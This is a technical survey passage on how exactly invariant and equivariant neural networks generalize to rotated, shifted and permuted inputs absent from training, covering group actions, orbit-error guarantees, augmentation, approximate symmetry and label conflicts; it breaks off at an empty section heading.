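# How exactly invariant models generalize to rotated, shifted and permuted inputs absent from training

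## Symmetry, invariance and inputs absent from training

In machine learning, a model is invariant to a transformation if transforming its input never changes its output. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs. Mirroring a photograph changes the pixels but not the animal, so the classifier should give the same answer for both. Engineers can train the model on transformed copies of the data, or build the architecture so that invariance holds whatever the model has learned. The two approaches often score similarly on familiar test data, but their scores differ on inputs unlike any in the training data.

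Luu, Luu and Thang (2026), in *GC-LIF*, tested how classifiers trained only on upright pictures of clothes handle pictures rotated by quarter-turns. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images in ten classes. An ordinary convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole image, classified 91.13% of upright test images correctly, but its accuracy averaged over all four quarter-turn orientations was 34.53%. That average includes the upright images, so its accuracy on the three turned orientations was about 16%, not far above the 10% expected from random guessing. A second network of matched size, with invariance to quarter-turns built in and also trained only on upright images, scored 91.37% both on upright images and over all four orientations. Training the ordinary network on randomly turned images raised its average to 87.72%, which recovered most of the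 loss.

Quarter-turns are a convenient case because, as Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) point out in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, they only rearrange the pixels of a square grid, without interpolation. Most other rotations require interpolation.

### Groups, orbits and the two kinds of symmetry

The four quarter-turns form a group, which is a set of reversible transformations where doing one after another always gives a transformation in the set. Turning an image by 90 degrees and then by 270 degrees returns it to where it started, so doing nothing, a turn by 0 degrees, is also a member. Turns by 0 and 90 degrees alone would not form a group, because two 90-degree turns make a 180-degree turn, which is not in the set. *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues, 2023) gives a compact formal definition, which also requires that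 the way successive transformations are grouped not affect the result.

A group action is a rule for how a group's members transform a particular kind of object. We write gx for the result of applying the transformation g to the input x. The "do nothing" member must leave x unchanged, and applying g₂ and then g₁ must give the same result as applying their combination g₁g₂. The same group can act differently on different kinds of object. For example, a quarter-turn moves the pixels of an image, rotates an arrow, and leaves the label "shirt" unchanged.

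The orbit of x is the set of all inputs that the group's transformations can produce from x. Under quarter-turns, a picture of a shirt has an orbit of four images, and a picture of a centred ring has an orbit of one.

A function f is invariant if f(gx) = f(x) for every input x and every g in the group. It is equivariant if f(gx) = g f(x), meaning that transforming the input transforms the output in a fixed, known way. Kvinge and colleagues give the example of an object detector. When the image turns, the boxes it draws around objects should turn too. The action on the output can differ from the action on the input, and *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) uses separate symbols for the two. Invariance is then the special case in which the action on the output does nothing.

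A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of inputs in training and in use. Data augmentation is training on transformed copies of the data, with the labels transformed to match. When an image is rotated, for example, a classifier's label stays the same, but a detector's bounding boxes must be rotated too.

| | Rotation | Translation | Permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | Turns by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees | Shifts by any whole number of pixels across and down | All reorderings of a three-item list |
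| Action | Pixels turn about the centre | The pattern moves across the grid | Entries change places |
| Orbit of one input | Four pictures of one shirt | One shirt at every position | The six orderings of [5, 3, 4] |
| Invariant output | The label "shirt" | The total brightness | Largest entry minus smallest, which is 2 |
| Equivariant output | A box around the collar | A map of where the edges lie | Each entry minus the mean: [1, −1, 0] |
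| Distribution shift | Upright in training, any turn in use | Centred in training, off-centre in use | Sorted in training, unsorted in use |
| Data augmentation | Add turned copies | Add shifted copies | Add shuffled copies |

The table covers only shifts in which every new input is a transformed copy of an input that the training data could have contained. Images from a new camera or of a new style of coat also shift the distribution, but rotating old images cannot produce them.

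Shifting a real image pushes some pixels past the edge, so theorists idealise an image as an infinite plane that is zero outside a finite frame. *HexaConv* (2018) states in a footnote that convolution is exactly translation equivariant only on such a plane.

### Stacking equivariant layers

Nearly every exactly invariant network rests on one short argument. Let φ₁ and φ₂ be equivariant layers and let p be an invariant last step, so that the model is f(x) = p(φ₂(φ₁(x))). Then

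f(gx) = p(φ₂(φ₁(gx))) = p(φ₂(g φ₁(x))) = p(g φ₂(φ₁(x))) = p(φ₂(φ₁(x))) = f(x).

The transformation g passes through each equivariant layer in turn, and the last step removes it. This works for any number of layers, provided that the action on each layer's output is the one under which the next layer is equivariant. The argument doesn't depend on the weights or the training data, so it holds for any x, both before and after training.

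Translation shows how this works in practice. A convolutional layer computes, at each position x, the sum over y of f(y)ψ(y − x), where f is now the image and ψ the filter. If the image shifts by t, the sum becomes that of f(y − t)ψ(y − x). Renaming y − t as y gives the sum of f(y)ψ(y − (x − t)), which is the old output at position x − t. The feature map has moved by t and is otherwise unchanged. A nonlinearity that treats every position alike preserves this. Adding up the feature map over all positions then gives an invariant number, because a shifted map has the same total. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, conclude that a convolutional network with a stride of one throughout and such a sum at the end gives the same output for any pattern and its shifted copies. (Stride is the spacing at which a layer keeps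 values; at one, it keeps them all.)

The same layer fails for rotation. A filter that responds to vertical edges does not respond to the same edges after a 90-degree rotation makes them horizontal. Cohen and Welling show that filtering a rotated image gives the same result as filtering the original with the filter rotated the opposite way, then rotating the output. In general, this differs from rotating the feature map that the unrotated filter produces on the original image.

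A model with invariant layers throughout is also invariant, since one invariant layer at the start makes everything after it invariant, but it discards information that later layers need. Invariant features record that an eye and a mouth are present but not how they are positioned relative to each other. Cohen and Welling compared the approaches on rotated handwritten digits. Their ordinary network had an error of 5.03%, a version that pooled over rotations after every layer had 3.21%, and one that stayed equivariant until the end had 2.28%. Training and test digits both came in random orientations, so these figures show how well the networks learned from limited data, not how they handled orientations absent from training.

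Without an invariant last step, a network with equivariant layers may not be invariant. Hölzl and colleagues built a network that ends in four feature vectors, one per orientation, and a quarter-turn of the image moves each vector into the next slot. One version condenses the four vectors into an invariant description. Another passes them to an ordinary linear classifier, which has separate weights for each slot and can therefore treat the orientations differently. The second version was 4.97 percentage points more accurate on average across nine image datasets, but it is not invariant, because turning the image can change its answer.

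Kvinge and colleagues prove that a network can be invariant as a whole even if neither of its halves is. Inspecting the layers can therefore establish invariance, but finding a layer that lacks the symmetry does not rule out invariance in the whole network.

### Full and partial invariance

Azulay and Weiss distinguish full from partial translation invariance. A fully invariant system gives the same output for any pattern and its shifted copy, while a partially invariant system does so only if the pattern, or something similar, was in the training set. Their example of a fully invariant system is a classifier that uses only an image's power spectrum (the strengths of its spatial frequencies, without their positions), which a shift doesn't change. For partial invariance, they give the example of a support vector machine, a classifier that fits a boundary between classes, trained on shifted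 copies of its data. It is invariant to shifts of the training patterns, but not necessarily to shifts of other patterns. The same distinction applies to rotations, permutations and any other group of transformations.

Data augmentation guarantees at most partial invariance. The training objective counts errors only on training images and their transformed copies, so a network can reduce that count to zero with a function that is invariant near those images and arbitrary elsewhere. Tai, Bailis and Valiant (2019), in *Equivariant Transformer Networks*, use the example of street signs, which keep their meaning when rotated or rescaled. They note that augmentation usually lowers test error but guarantees nothing for data outside the training set. Jegelka and Tahmasebi (2025), in *Recent developments in geometric machine learning*, call augmentation simple but note that it "does not guarantee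 invariance everywhere".

Experiments bear this out, with some qualification. Azulay and Weiss trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with different augmentation procedures. Each procedure reduced sensitivity to shifts mainly for images made by that same procedure. A network without subsampling, the practice of keeping only every s-th value of a feature map, stayed perfectly invariant even on shrunken images against a black background, at sizes it had never received in training. Its accuracy was about the same as that of a similar network with subsampling. (Most convolutional networks in use do subsample, and a shift of one pixel can change their answers.)

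Networks can have similar accuracy even when only one is exactly invariant. Moskalev and colleagues trained two small networks on handwritten digits in all four quarter-turn orientations. The network with the symmetry built in reached 94.6% accuracy, and the one without it reached 94.0%. But the squared distance between the raw class scores for a digit and for its rotated copy was zero in the first network and 98.6 in the second. The second network had learned separate features for each orientation, which happened to produce the right class, so there is little reason to expect it to do the same on unfamiliar images.

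Even on familiar kinds of image, the learned symmetry tends to be approximate. In *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026), an unconstrained image classifier trained with rotations of up to 180 degrees either way still had an equivariance error of 0.1791. Equivariance error is the difference between transforming the input before the model and transforming the output after it. The classifier's accuracy ranged from 85.00% to 86.50% across the four quarter-turns. On upright images, its accuracy was 86.50%, down from 87.96% without augmentation. The version with built-in rotation symmetry scored between 88.44% and 88.58% across the quarter-turns.

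Kvinge and colleagues found, however, that invariance learned from augmentation carries over mildly to some unfamiliar data, such as images with common kinds of corruption. The models also looked invariant on images from an entirely different domain, but the researchers suspect that the models may simply have been insensitive to those inputs. An augmented model may well behave properly outside its training distribution, but its training doesn't guarantee this, so the model has to be tested on the new data.

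Full invariance does not guarantee accuracy either. A classifier that labels every input "shirt" is fully invariant to every group, and Kvinge and colleagues found networks with random weights that were more invariant than trained ones. If a rotation-invariant classifier mistakes an upright shirt for a coat, it makes the same mistake on every rotated copy of that shirt, because its error is constant along an orbit.

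### Where the idea came from

The idea predates its current terminology. Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, described a layered network designed to recognise a pattern anywhere on the input grid. All cells in one plane had the same pattern of input connections, shifted from cell to cell, so a feature that moved would excite a neighbouring cell instead. Each cell in the next layer responded if any cell in a small patch of that plane did, and in the last layer a single cell covered the whole input. Fukushima presented five digits, twenty times each, at random positions and without labels. Each digit came to excite its own last-layer cell, and he reported that the digit's position did not affect this response at all.

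Fukushima wrote in a footnote that the random positions were unnecessary and that learning was generally easier with every digit in one fixed place. The network's tolerance to shifts absent from training therefore came from its wiring, not from the training examples. But a simulation with five digits is weak evidence that shifts don't affect the response "at all". Deeper planes also had fewer cells, the sort of subsampling that Azulay and Weiss later identified as breaking exact invariance.

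Fukushima's design inspired the convolutional networks that Yann LeCun and colleagues trained from 1989. *A General Theory of Equivariant CNNs on Homogeneous Spaces* (2018) classifies LeCun's network as the case in which the group contains only translations. In 2016, Cohen and Welling noticed that the proof for translation uses little more than the group structure, so they transformed filters by the members of a chosen group instead of only shifting them. When the group includes quarter-turns, the network applies each filter at every position in all four orientations. Other researchers soon extended the construction to hexagonal grids, three-dimensional volumes and spheres.

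Cohen and Welling's main argument for their networks was that a network with a built-in symmetry should need fewer examples. Jegelka and Tahmasebi now list robustness and generalization beyond the training distribution as a separate reason to build in symmetry. According to Hölzl and colleagues, mainstream image models still rarely build in geometric symmetries other than translation, partly because doing so takes more computation, and learn the rest from very large training sets.

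## What exact invariance guarantees, and what it does not

Any exactly invariant model is robust to transformed inputs, however little training data it had, and the proof takes a few lines.

### Equal error along an orbit

The proof has three premises. The model is invariant, so f(gx) = f(x). The correct labels are invariant too, so y(gx) = y(x), where y(x) is the correct label for x. The loss ℓ, a number that measures how bad a prediction is, depends only on the prediction and the correct label. Then, for every input x and every g in the group,

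ℓ(f(gx), y(gx)) = ℓ(f(x), y(x)).

Replacing x with gx changes neither the prediction nor the label, so the loss stays the same. This is true even if neither x nor gx was in the training data, because the proof doesn't depend on that data.

Engineers can satisfy the first premise through the architecture and the third through the choice of loss. A loss that weighted mistakes on off-centre images more heavily would violate the third. The second premise depends on the task, so engineers have to check it separately. If the labels are noisy, each label only has to be as likely for gx as for x, and the equation then holds for the expected loss.

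The same reasoning covers whole distributions. Suppose that a rule γ assigns a transformation to each test input X, and the model receives γ(X)X instead of X. The loss is the same for each X, so the average is the same:

E[ℓ(f(γ(X)X), y(γ(X)X))] = E[ℓ(f(X), y(X))].

The rule can be random and can depend on the input. For example, it could rotate only the shirts, or rotate each image to the orientation an attacker thinks most likely to cause a mistake.

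*The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) describes drawing an input in two stages, first an orbit and then a point on it. The paper uses this for distributions that are uniform on each orbit, but the second stage could follow any distribution. When the premises hold, the expected error depends only on the first stage. A measured test error therefore applies to any new distribution with the same distribution over orbits, whatever the inputs' poses.

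Because each input's loss stays the same when the input is transformed, the median loss, the worst loss and the share of inputs above any loss threshold are also unchanged. *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models* (2026) applies this to estimates of how many steps ahead a model's predictions stay reliable. The method uses held-out data to make each estimate hold with a chosen probability. If the model is exactly equivariant, held-out data from a narrow range of orientations is enough to make the estimates hold with the same probability at every other orientation. A model whose architecture does not enforce the symmetry needs new data from those orientations or an assumption about how smoothly its errors vary.

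### Equivariant outputs

For a model whose output should turn with the input, let ρ(g) be the matrix by which g acts on outputs. The premises become f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x) and y(gx) = ρ(g)y(x). If the error is the distance between the prediction and the correct answer, then

‖f(gx) − y(gx)‖ = ‖ρ(g)(f(x) − y(x))‖.

This equals ‖f(x) − y(x)‖ for every possible error only if ρ(g) preserves the norm, meaning it never changes a vector's length. Rotations, reflections and reorderings of entries all preserve Euclidean length.

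Exact equivariance to scaling does not guarantee the same error on an enlarged image if the error is measured in pixels. Suppose a detector is exactly equivariant to scaling and misplaces the corner of a box by 3 pixels. On a copy of the image at twice the size, it misplaces the corner by 6 pixels. Dividing the error by the size of the object would restore the guarantee, because the loss would then satisfy ℓ(ρ(g)a, ρ(g)b) = ℓ(a, b) for all outputs a and b.

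The norm must also be the one the loss uses. An error of (1, 0) has length 1 under both the Euclidean norm and the sum of absolute values. After a 45-degree rotation, its Euclidean length is still 1, but the sum of absolute values is about 1.41.

*Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) proves a converse. If a model's error is constant along orbits for every equivariant target, the model must be equivariant. For any input x, some equivariant target agrees with the model f at x. The error there is zero, so it must also be zero at gx, where the target is ρ(g)f(x). Hence f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x). The proof assumes that only the identity transformation leaves an input unchanged, which ensures that such a target always exists. A model without the symmetry can still have constant error on a particular task, but its architecture cannot guarantee this for every task.

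### Training on a narrow range of orientations

*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026) tests the argument on world models, networks that predict how an action will change a situation. An encoder turns the current state into a list of numbers, and a predictor uses that list and an action to predict the list for the next state. Wang measures error as the squared prediction error divided by the squared size of the actual change, so a model that always predicts no change scores 1.

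Wang's proposition assumes that the encoder and the predictor are both equivariant and that the group acts on the encoder's output by an orthogonal matrix ρ(g), which preserves Euclidean length. If every recorded transition is rotated by g, each prediction error and each actual change is multiplied by ρ(g). Their lengths stay the same, so the ratio of error to change does too, whatever the weights are. The dynamics must also have the symmetry, so that the rotated transitions could really occur.

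Wang trained the models on a limited range of orientations, such as 0 to 90 degrees about one axis, then rotated a single held-out test set into other orientations. The orbit error ratio is the error on transformed test inputs divided by the error on the same inputs untransformed. For the simulated tasks, Wang computes this ratio at the worst unseen orientation.

| Task | Equivariant model, error at every orientation | Unconstrained model, seen error | Unconstrained model, worst unseen error | Orbit error ratio, equivariant and unconstrained |
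|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block, state given directly | 0.0105 | 0.0166 | 0.269 | 1.00 and 16.2 |
| Pushing a block, learned encoder | 0.256 | 1.14 | 15.70 | 1.00 and 12.7 |
| Rotating 3D point clouds, learned encoder | 0.228 | 0.307 | 5.28 | 1.00 and 17.2 |

In the last two rows, the ratios are medians of five training runs but the errors come from a single run, so dividing the errors does not give exactly the ratios shown. The unconstrained model's ratio varied considerably between runs, from 8.1 to 23.2 on the point clouds.

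In the block-pushing task, the unconstrained model failed on the orientation of the block. Its error there rose from 0.77 to 2.33, which is worse than the error of 1 from predicting no change. Its error on the position of the pusher rose from 0.0018 to 0.089, still far below 1. The pusher's motion is close to a linear function of the inputs, and a linear relationship learned at some angles extends to others. The block's rotation is not linear, and the training data did not determine how the model would predict it at unseen angles.

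Wang also used 1,240 one-step transitions from 40 episodes of DROID, a dataset of real robot arm recordings. The arms mostly pointed down, with a median deviation of 11 degrees. On held-out recordings at their original orientations, the equivariant model had an error of 0.003 and the unconstrained model 0.004. Averaged over random 3D rotations of the same recordings, the orbit error ratio was 1.000 for the equivariant model and 11.4 for the unconstrained one. For rotations about the vertical axis alone, the ratios were 1.000 and 7.4. The unconstrained model had about 4.5 times as many parameters, so a lack of capacity does not explain its failure.

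This is a small, single-author study run on a laptop. The unconstrained models in these comparisons were trained without rotated copies of the data. Wang rotated the robot recordings by computation and did not tilt a physical robot, so the result does not establish that a tilted arm would respond to gravity and its motors in the same way.

The ratio of 1.000 is also not independent evidence for the proposition. As Wang points out, the proposition implies this ratio, so measuring it only checks that the code implements the premises. The informative results are that training did not damage the symmetry and that the unconstrained model failed on the same data. On another synthetic task in Wang's results, the equivariant model has a ratio of 1.17. The proposition implies a ratio of exactly 1 when each orientation contains a rotated copy of the same test set, so either the test samples differed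 between orientations or a premise failed slightly.

### Uniform error is not low error

The theorem determines the ratio between errors but not their size. In Wang's experiments on the point-cloud task, the equivariant model's error fell from 0.939 with 16 training transitions to 0.433 with 512, and at each data size it was the same at all orientations. With 512 transitions, the unconstrained model's error was 3.15 across all rotations but 0.217 on the seen orientations. That is about half the equivariant model's error, so the unconstrained model is better for someone who will use only those orientations.

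Built-in symmetry can raise the error if the architecture cannot represent the interactions in the task. In another of Wang's experiments, two objects exerted a turning force on each other, which the basic equivariant layers could not represent. The equivariant model had an error of 0.30 on seen orientations, against 0.07 for an unconstrained model given the same information. Across rotations, the unconstrained model's error grew by a median factor of 11.7, while the equivariant model's error stayed at 0.30.

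If an exactly rotation-invariant classifier mislabels an image, it gives every rotated copy the same wrong label. Taking a vote over its predictions on several rotated copies therefore can't correct the mistake, though this common remedy sometimes works for an unconstrained classifier.

The guarantee also applies only within an orbit, so the model's error can be anything on an object whose orbit is absent from training. *On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter* (2026) tests networks trained to predict how the molecules in a material align. The test used arrangements around a point defect, which were absent from training. The best equivariant models had errors of roughly 0.04 to 0.07, and most unconstrained models without augmentation did poorly. But unconstrained models with augmentation came close to the equivariant ones and sometimes beat them.

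Under permutation, a set larger than any in training belongs to a new orbit, because reordering items doesn't change how many there are. A network that sums a feature of each item and passes the total to further layers is invariant to order at any set size. But the total for twenty items is about twice the total for ten, and the later layers may never have received a total that large in training.

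Small perturbations can fall outside the group too. In *Alias-Free Convnets*, Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023) attacked networks whose output is exactly invariant when an image shifts by whole pixels and wraps around at the edges. Shifting the images by a fraction of a pixel still lowered the networks' accuracy. A smoothly moving camera produces mostly fractional shifts, which the whole-pixel guarantee does not cover.

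With several objects, the right group can be smaller than it first appears. Turning one object alone gives an equivalent problem if the objects do not affect each other, but if they push on each other, the whole scene has to move together for the problem to stay equivalent. A new relative arrangement of interacting objects therefore belongs to a new orbit, and Wang treats generalization to such arrangements as something the model has to learn.

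### The contrast with sample efficiency

The better-known argument for symmetry is sample efficiency, which is how few training examples a model needs to reach a given error on the training distribution. Two extreme cases show that sample efficiency is distinct from the guarantee.

In the first case, training data is plentiful but every object appears in one pose. An unconstrained model can learn the task in that pose as well as an invariant one, because it has enough examples to do so without built-in symmetry. Tests in the same pose will therefore show no advantage for the invariant model. Its only advantage is a guarantee that its error will stay the same when the same objects are tested in other poses, which the unconstrained model lacks.

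In the second case, the training data and the inputs in use are both already uniform over poses. Transforming the inputs leaves their distribution unchanged, so there is no shift for the guarantee to protect against. Symmetry can then help only by improving sample efficiency. An invariant model treats all members of an orbit as a single example, so theory predicts that, for a group with |G| members, it needs about |G| times fewer examples.

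Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tried to measure that factor directly. The models had to label points on a ring according to alternating petals. The number of petals, which set the size of the rotation group, ranged from 1 to 12. Adly counted the examples each model needed to reach 80% accuracy and measured how the saving grew with the size of the group. A slope of 1 would match the theory. The estimate was 1.28, but the more cautious interval ran from −0.63 to 1.72, and a repeat with finer steps in the amount of data gave −0.82. Adly calls the study exploratory, and it is too noisy to confirm or refute the prediction. More clearly, a control model with the same structure but the wrong rotation angles did worse than a model with no constraint.

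Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025) observe in *To Augment or Not to Augment?* that results on the benefits of equivariance almost always assume that an input x and its transformed copy gx are equally likely. They tested this assumption by training a classifier to tell original data from randomly rotated copies. If all orientations were equally likely in the data, the classifier could do no better than 50%. It did much better on several standard benchmarks, including QM9 (small molecules) and ModelNet40 (3D shapes), so those datasets have strongly preferred orientations. A model can therefore do well on a test set with the same preferred orientations and still fail in the others.

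An invariant model can also be at a disadvantage on familiar data if that data has preferred orientations. Lawrence and colleagues give the example of the digits 6 and 9, which are easy to tell apart as people write them but look much alike when one is turned upside down. A rotation-invariant model has to ignore the angle, which is a useful clue here.

An invariance guarantee and better performance on the training distribution can each occur without the other. Wang's models had the guarantee but no advantage on the training distribution. On ordinary image datasets, Hölzl and colleagues' non-invariant network with equivariant layers beat the standard network by an average of 10.26 percentage points when both were trained from scratch. This may be because edges and textures occur at many angles even in upright pictures, so sharing filters across angles reduces the data needed even though the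 objects themselves are never rotated.

### When the symmetry is only approximate

Suppose the outputs change by at most e, for every input x and every transformation g:

‖f(gx) − f(x)‖ ≤ e.

A loss is Lipschitz with constant C if changing the prediction by some amount changes the loss by at most C times that amount. With invariant labels it follows at once that

|ℓ(f(gx), y(gx)) − ℓ(f(x), y(x))| ≤ Ce.

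For cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, C is 2 if e bounds the change in each class score before the scores are converted to probabilities. The equivariant version replaces f(x) with ρ(g)f(x) in the first inequality and again requires the group's action on outputs to leave the loss unchanged. Setting e to zero recovers the exact theorem.

Accuracy needs a different argument, because a tiny change in the scores can make a right answer wrong. The margin is the gap between the highest class score and the second highest. A transformation can lower the top score by at most e and raise any other score by at most e, so the predicted class cannot change if the margin exceeds 2e. With scores of 4.0 and 3.5, the prediction cannot change at e = 0.2, because the scores can get no closer than 3.8 and 3.7. At e = 0.3 they can reach 3.7 and 3.8, so the prediction can change. Any reshuffling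 within orbits can therefore change accuracy by at most the share of test inputs with margins of 2e or less.

Broken symmetry also sets a minimum on the error. Hoyos, Ubaru and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Symmetry as Algebra*, take the model's predictions for all transformed copies of an input and turn each one back to the original frame. The correct answer is then the same vector t for every copy, so the average squared error over the orbit splits into two parts:

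average of ‖p_g − t‖² = ‖p̄ − t‖² + average of ‖p_g − p̄‖².

Here p_g is the turned-back prediction for the copy gx, and p̄ is the average of these predictions. The last term is their spread, which can be computed without labels and is a lower bound on the average squared error.

### How errors accumulate

A network in which every layer is nearly equivariant may be far from equivariant as a whole. Let each layer have an equivariance error of at most ε₁, ε₂ and so on, and let L₂ be the largest factor by which the second layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. For two layers, adding and subtracting φ₂(gφ₁(x)) gives

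‖φ₂(φ₁(gx)) − gφ₂(φ₁(x))‖ ≤ ‖φ₂(φ₁(gx)) − φ₂(gφ₁(x))‖ + ‖φ₂(gφ₁(x)) − gφ₂(φ₁(x))‖ ≤ L₂ε₁ + ε₂.

The second layer stretches the first layer's error and adds its own. Repeating the step gives a rule for any depth, which *VN-Transformer* (2022) states as a proposition. If e_k is the bound after k layers, then

e_k = L_k e_{k−1} + ε_k.

If ten layers each have an error of 0.001 and none stretches distances, the bound is 0.01. If every layer can double distances, the bound is 0.001 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 1.02. *Neural Dimensional Analysis* (2026) extends the argument to networks that branch and rejoin, where each local error grows along every path to the output.

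These are worst cases. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) notes that later layers can shrink an error as well as magnify it, and that the total can differ from the sum of the layers' separate contributions. The bound can also be hard to compute. *VN-Transformer* adds a tiny violation of equivariance to its linear layers to stabilise training. The paper determines how much those layers can stretch distances, but not how much its attention layers can, so the proposition gives no number for the complete network.

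The same growth happens when a program applies one model repeatedly, as in a simulation. If each step adds an error of ε and can multiply earlier errors by up to L, the bound on the total error after M steps is ε(1 + L + … + L^(M−1)). This bound levels off at ε/(1 − L) if L is below 1, grows in proportion to M if L equals 1, and grows exponentially if L is above 1. Hoyos and colleagues proved the linear and exponential laws and checked the proofs in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.

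Hoyos and colleagues also measured the consequences in models that predict the forces between atoms. Such models can be used to relax a crystal, which means moving its atoms step by step until the forces vanish. They relaxed crystals from four different starting orientations, which should make no physical difference. With one version of Orb-v3, which learned its rotational symmetry from data, the symmetry type of the relaxed crystal depended on the starting orientation in 47% of 150 cases. With MACE-MP-0, which has the symmetry built in, this happened in 3% of 80 cases. That is within the noise, since repeating a run from the same orientation changed the result in 1 to 5% of cases. The two models also differ in their training data, so this is an imperfect comparison of architectures. But correcting only the part of each predicted force that the crystal's symmetry forbids reduced the dependence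 on orientation to at most 2%, which suggests that the broken symmetry is the main cause.

### A small error on training inputs

All these upper bounds require e to hold on every input the model will receive. Measuring e on training inputs, or on similar test inputs, doesn't establish that, because a function can be invariant near those inputs and arbitrary elsewhere.

A limit on how fast the function can change gives some protection. Suppose e is at most e₀ at a training input x₀, the model stretches distances by at most a factor K, and the transformations preserve distances. For an input x at distance d from x₀, going from f(gx) to f(gx₀), then to f(x₀), then to f(x), gives

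‖f(gx) − f(x)‖ ≤ e₀ + 2Kd.

This is useful only close to the training data, and K can be very large for a deep network. *DUET* (2023) has a related bound for a training image under transformations absent from training, which also depends on how much the network can stretch distances. Training on every member of a finite group removes that gap for the training images themselves, but not for other images. The definition of e also matters. *Approximate Equivariance via Projection-based Regularisation* (Berndt and Stühmer, 2026) defines a "worst-case" error that takes the worst transformation in the group but averages over inputs, so it can be small even when the error on a rare input is large.

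Experiments have found such failures. In *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020), networks trained with augmentation gave nearly constant outputs along the orbits of inputs like their training data, but on a different dataset their outputs varied more along each orbit, and the amount of variation differed much more between training runs. *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (2024) examines a harder case, in which some classes appear in training at every rotation and others only at some. The paper's theory predicts that an ordinary network will recognise the partly covered classes at the missing rotations only if the classes are distinct enough and the rotations in each orbit lie close enough together. On rotated handwritten digits, fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks all failed in the predicted way and did not apply the symmetry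 they had learned on some classes to the others.

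## Checking that the task has the symmetry

The orbit-error theorem assumes that the correct labels have the same symmetry as the model, so applying a transformation from the group to an input must either keep its label or change it in the expected way. An engineer who wants to rely on the theorem has to check that this holds for the task. The engineer also has to check that transformed inputs will occur in use, because the guarantee is useful only if they do. For example, a guarantee about upside-down pages is no use for a scanner that receives every page upright, even if it is true.

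### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance

Wang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, combined the two questions into a classification. Take an input x that occurs in the data and a transformation g. The model's equivariance is correct if gx also occurs and has the label that the symmetry predicts. It is incorrect if gx occurs but has a different label, and extrinsic if gx never occurs. A follow-up with the same first author, *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023), applies these definitions to each input separately, because one task can contain all three cases. Its example is digit recognition:

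| Digit | After a half-turn | Equivariance | Effect on a model invariant to half-turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Still a 0 | Correct | None of its errors come from the symmetry |
| 6 | Looks like a 9 | Incorrect | Some error is unavoidable |
| 4 | Not a digit | Extrinsic | No label conflict, but accuracy may rise or fall |

These definitions refer to a single distribution of inputs, so a symmetry's classification can change when the distribution shifts. In the experiment on pictures of clothes, quarter-turns were extrinsic for the upright training images but correct for the turned test images. If turning a garment had changed its label, they would have been incorrect for the test images, and nothing in the training set would have revealed it. Answering the first question for poses missing from the training data therefore requires knowledge of the task or newly labelled examples in those poses.

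Extrinsic equivariance sometimes helps even if the transformed inputs never occur. Wang, Park and colleagues gave networks two images of three toy ducks, the second with all the ducks turned by a multiple of 45 degrees, and the task was to identify the turn. The researchers then altered the images in several ways, such as by tilting the camera, so that rotating an image no longer produced one that could occur. An equivariant network still beat an ordinary convolutional network of similar size in every case, especially with little data.

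Invariance can also lower accuracy. Lawrence and colleagues used a dataset of two interleaved spirals at different heights. An unconstrained model can separate the spirals with a horizontal plane. A model invariant to vertical shifts can't use height, so it has to learn the winding boundary between them, which is much harder. Training an unconstrained network on vertically shifted copies of the data lowered its accuracy, and the drop grew with the share of points that height alone could separate.

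### The error that conflicting labels force

An invariant classifier gives one answer for a whole orbit. Suppose an orbit contains inputs with label A, which occur with probability a, and inputs with label B, which occur with probability b. If the model answers A, it is wrong with probability b, and if it answers B, it is wrong with probability a. Its error on that orbit is therefore at least the smaller of a and b. With more than two labels, the best answer is the most common one, and the model gets everything else wrong. Adding up the orbits gives

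error ≥ sum over orbits O of [P(O) − max over labels y of P(O, y)],

where P(O) is the probability that an input lies in O, and P(O, y) is the probability that it lies in O and has label y. More training data or a larger network cannot lower this bound. An unconstrained model doesn't face it, because it can give different answers within an orbit.

Suppose each of the ten digits makes up 10% of inputs, and turning any 6 upside down gives a 9 that is equally common. A classifier invariant to half-turns then gets at least 10% of all inputs wrong, which is half of the 6s and 9s. If 6s made up 15% of inputs and 9s only 5%, it could label every 6 and 9 as a 6 and limit the error to 5%. If the digits were equally common but only 40% of the 6s had an exact counterpart among the 9s, the lower bound on the error would be 4%.

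Real handwriting is less ambiguous than this. Lawrence and colleagues treat an upside-down 6 as similar to a handwritten 9 but not identical to it. If so, the labels do respect the symmetry. Their results on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, support this. A network averaged over all four quarter-turns, and therefore exactly invariant to half-turns, reached 98.0% accuracy. That is well above the 90% ceiling in the first calculation, so few of the 6s and 9s can be exact upside-down copies of each other.

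In one version of the duck experiment, the labels conflicted with the rotation symmetry. The researchers reversed the sign of the correct turn whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one, so rotating both images could change the label by swapping the ducks' left-right order. Of the eight possible turns, two (0 and 180 degrees) are their own reverse, so their labels stay the same. For the other six, half of each orbit has one label and half has the other. An equivariant network's accuracy can therefore be at most 2/8 × 1 + 6/8 × 0.5 = 62.5%. Wang and colleagues report that their equivariant network matched this limit and that the ordinary network did better.

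For numerical targets, the best single answer is the average target over the orbit, weighted by how often each input occurs. The squared error is then at least the variance of the targets within the orbit. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (Berman, Ginesin and colleagues, 2025) extended these bounds to calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. In the paper's experiments, a mismatch between the model's symmetry and the data's could worsen both calibration and accuracy.

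### Mirror images and gravity

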